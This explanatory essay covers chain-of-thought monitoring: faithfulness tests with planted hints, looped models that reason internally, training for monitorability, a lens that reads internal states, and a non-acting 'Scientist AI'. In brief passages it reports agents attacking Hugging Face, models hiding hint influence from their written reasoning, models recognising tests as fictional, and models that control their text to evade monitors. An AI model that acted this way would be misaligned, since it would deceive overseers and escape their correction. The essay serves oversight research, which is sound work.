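Readable reasoning has already helped investigators explain one serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Using the text to prevent an incident is harder, because a monitor has to recognise the relevant passage in time.

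### Planted hints

Monitoring also depends on whether the text matches the reasoning that produced the answer, a property called faithfulness. Researchers can't check this directly because the model's real reasoning is hard to interpret, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

In one common test, researchers ask a model the same question twice and add a hint the second time, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

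The test needs a correction for chance, because models sometimes change their answers even without a hint. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 would have done so without the hint. The hint then accounts for only about 80 of the switches. If the text mentions the hint in 60 of those 80 cases, the corrected rate is 75%, compared with 60% over all 100 switches.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments of this kind. One compared three reasoning models, which learn to write out their working before answering, with models that don't. The reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but the study used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. In another, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

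A developer who tested only harmful hints would therefore conclude that the text was almost completely faithful, while one who tested only helpful hints would conclude the opposite. An average over equal numbers of both would be about 48%, which describes neither case. Part of the gap may arise because the model would have solved some puzzles anyway. In those cases the helpful hint didn't change its answer, so leaving the hint out of the text isn't unfaithful. To rule this out, a test has to use puzzles that the model gets wrong without help.

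Researchers can also edit the reasoning text to see whether the model's choice changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the robot's model chooses the same route after the second half of its reasoning is deleted, the choice probably didn't depend on that half. If replacing "the door is locked" with "the door is open" changes the route, that sentence affected the choice.

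These experiments all involve some tampering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is the office door wider than the lab door?" and "Is the lab door wider than the office door?", with a plausible explanation for each. At least one explanation must be wrong, and neither shows why the model tends to answer yes. Reasoning models were more faithful overall, but not entirely faithful.

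### Reasoning text that has nothing to do with the problem

When writing text improves a model's answers, the text's meaning may not be the reason. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested this by training models from scratch on problems that a formal solver can solve. Each training example contained a problem, the solver's steps and the solution, so a program could check whether a model's own steps were valid.

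The models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on corrupted examples, whose steps had no relation to the problem. For the delivery robot, this would be like pairing a map and its correct route with the record of a search through a different building. These models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike those in training.

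This is strong evidence that text can improve a model's answers without meaning what it seems to mean. It is weaker evidence about a large language model trained on a huge amount of human writing that writes in English about an unfamiliar task. Such a model might rely on the meaning of its text more than a small model trained on one kind of problem. To find out, developers would have to change the text and see how the model's answers change.

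*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), by Kambhampati and colleagues, criticises several habits that come from treating a model's intermediate text as thought, such as assuming that readable steps make a correct solution more likely or that longer text means a harder problem. This criticism is consistent with Kambhampati's proposal to give agents a readable interface. That interface exists to communicate with people, so its symbols have to mean what people mean by them. Training that rewards only correct solutions doesn't give the intermediate text that property.

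### Text that a monitor can use

A monitor may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) follows earlier work in defining monitorability as how well an observer can tell specific things about what a model is doing, such as that it is about to do harm. Suppose the robot's text reads "I will use the fire exit because it is the shortest route", but the model actually copied the route from an old note. The stated reason is false, but a monitor can still learn the plan from the text and stop the robot from using the fire exit.

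Faithful text can also leave out facts that a monitor needs. Suppose a robot writes, "The corridor is clear, so I will take it." This may be true and may have influenced the robot's choice, but it omits that the robot is carrying a parcel it has no permission to move. *Lie to Me* reports earlier work which found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families.

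*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two easy-to-apply measures, legibility and coverage. Roughly, legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer. Any capable language model can do the scoring from a standard prompt. But a complete and convincing argument could score well on both even if it played no part in the model's decision, so these measures don't replace tests that change the text.

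### What reasoning inside costs and saves

The commercial argument for looping is that it lowers costs. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

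Going through 100 layers twice takes about as much computing per token as going through 200 similar layers once, so in this example looping saves memory but not computing. To save computing too, the model has to write fewer tokens or skip some of the work. If the 200-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, it runs 200,000 layer passes. If the looped model needs only 400 tokens, it runs 80,000, or 60% fewer. But some of that saving comes from leaving out text that a monitor could have read.

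Extra passes don't help automatically. The company Digisensus describes its own test in *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*. It took two finished models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 125 billion, and ran some of their middle layers two or three times without retraining. Each pass moved the internal state only part of the way towards the layers' output:

> new state = state + (1/K) × (output of the layers − state)

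where K is the number of passes. Digisensus tried dozens of settings for the smaller model and 34 for the larger, and none improved accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test beyond chance. Even running the same settings twice changed 233 of 12,032 answers. An earlier paper that Digisensus cites had found a gain of 2.6 percentage points in a much smaller model. This doesn't count against models that learn to use loops during training, but it suggests that a developer can't add internal reasoning to a finished model just by repeating some layers. The models answered without a chain of thought, so the test doesn't compare internal reasoning with text.

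Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it out. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a partly looped model, had 8.6 times the odds of the next best model of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought. If the next best model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. The test can't show how much of Astra's advantage comes from looping, because a more capable model may need fewer written steps anyway.

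Developers can also pay for more reasoning text. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, OpenAI found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing. If it cost a fifth as much per token as the stronger model and wrote eight times as many tokens, each task would cost 60% more. That may not matter for a robot that makes a few dozen deliveries a day, but it would matter for a company that answers millions of requests.

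### Whether readable reasoning will last

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the design by saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Hashim reads this as an argument that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. In the example with 1,000 steps, doubling the depth cuts the minimum from ten passes to five, so the model must still write some text. But tasks of between 100 and 200 steps no longer require any. Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

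OpenAI's November 2026 study, whose authors include Pachocki and Korbak, looked for the causes. Its two indirect measures were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control the contents of its chain of thought. Models that were better at predicting text to begin with also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could give a model more control over its chain of thought. The researchers conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

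So architecture is only part of the problem, as Pachocki argued, and a company that avoided loops would still see some decline. But the study acknowledges that the measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning. Inc. Russia also reports that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors.

Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. Suppose the robot takes the door and the corridor equally often, so its route carries one bit of information. Text that always reads "I will choose the best route" gives no information about the route, while text that reads "the door is shut, so I will use the corridor" exactly when the robot takes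 the corridor gives the full bit. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't teach the model which phrases a monitor looks for.

Bakker and Anwar's team tried this on three models whose text they or others had made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, and monitoring improved in all three. Unsafe responses also became easier to predict in models with undamaged text. But text can be informative without explaining anything. The sentence "I will use the corridor" is just as informative about the route without a reason attached, and so would be an arbitrary code, such as writing "blue" before every trip through the corridor. A developer who wants reasons that people can understand has to test for them separately.

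### Words that a model has not written

If a model does more of its reasoning internally, people may still be able to recover some of it as words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present a method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For every token in the model's vocabulary, they estimate how a small change to an internal state would affect the model's chance of producing that token, now or later in the text, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts. The resulting "Jacobian lens" turns an internal state into a ranked list of the words that state tends to make the model produce.

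The averaging matters because a state can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one sentence. After "the office door is", for example, many different states might make "locked" more likely. The average keeps only what a state does across different contexts.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another example, the lens showed that the model had recognised a bug in code it was reading. In tests for misbehaviour, the lens sometimes showed that a model had recognised the test as fictional.

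Finding a word doesn't show that the model used it, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed or suppressed the states that the lens identifies. With these states suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the concept "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These experiments are better evidence than the word lists alone because they connect readable words to what the model can do.

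In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and most of the model's internal features lie outside the part it can read. So the model may represent a bomb even if "bomb" doesn't appear in the list. The lens also relies on a vocabulary of human words that the model has learned to produce. An agent that learned from sensors and motors alone, an approach Silver and Sutton's argument might support, would have no such vocabulary until someone taught it one.

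### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the 2025 paper on monitoring, and his colleagues propose a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that powerful agents will tend to preserve themselves and compete with people, so their Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and no way to act on the world. It would have a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would assign probabilities to their outputs.

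Here readable language has a different job from the one it has in a chain of thought. The readable part is the knowledge itself, a set of statements with probabilities, rather than a record of working towards one answer. Suppose the robot's morning deliveries are often late, and the system has two theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of being on time after an overnight charge |
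|---|---|---|
| The battery is low in the mornings | 60% | 90% |
| The lift is busy in the mornings | 40% | 40% |

The manager asks whether the robot will be on time tomorrow if she charges it overnight. The inference machine weights each theory's forecast by the probability of that theory, so the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. She charges it, and it is late. Lateness had a 10% chance under the battery theory and a 60% chance under the lift theory, so the probability of the battery theory falls to 20% and the lift theory's rises to 80%. If she asks the same question again, the answer is 50%.

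The manager can read both theories and see why the answer changed. The answer is also an action-contingent prediction of what will happen if someone charges the robot. The design therefore combines readable statements with the kind of checking Sutton wants. The 2025 paper presents the design as a research plan, so the example illustrates how such a system should behave but isn't evidence of how well one works.

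### Making a probability answer to experience

Revising probabilities by the right formula doesn't guarantee that they will match what happens. Suppose neither theory about the late deliveries is right. The real cause is that the lab keeps its door shut most mornings, and only 10% of the robot's deliveries after an overnight charge are on time. As late deliveries accumulate, almost all the probability will move to the lift theory, because its forecast of 40% is less wrong than 90%. The system will then forecast 40% every morning, which is 30 percentage points too high.

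To detect this, someone has to record the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes. Over 100 mornings with a forecast of 40%, the robot would be on time about ten times. The Brier score would be about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. The gap would show that the system needs another theory, but it would not identify the lab door as the cause.

The forecast also has to be definite enough to check. "More than five people will be waiting for the lift at nine" can be proved wrong, but "the lift is usually busy" is consistent with almost any morning. A person or a program has to record the result without relying on the system's own account of what happened, so that the system can't grade its own forecasts.

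A system that can't act depends on other people to run the tests. If the manager charges the robot overnight only when the forecast is above 50%, she will stop once it falls to 40%, and the system will get no more evidence about overnight charging. The note about the locked door had the same problem. She could avoid it by charging the robot on a few randomly chosen nights, whatever the forecast.

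The readable theories must also determine the probabilities. If a neural network produces the 70% and a separate program attaches a sentence about the battery, the forecast could be well calibrated even though the sentence played no part in producing it. An engineer can test for this in a similar way to testing a chain of thought, by removing the battery theory, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer falls to the 40% that the lift theory alone implies.

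Statements that can't be checked are still hard to evaluate. Suppose the system gives a 90% probability that a courier came last Tuesday, but any trace of a visit is gone. The manager can only go by the system's record on statements she can check, as she would with an informant, and that record may not reflect its accuracy about visits that left no trace.
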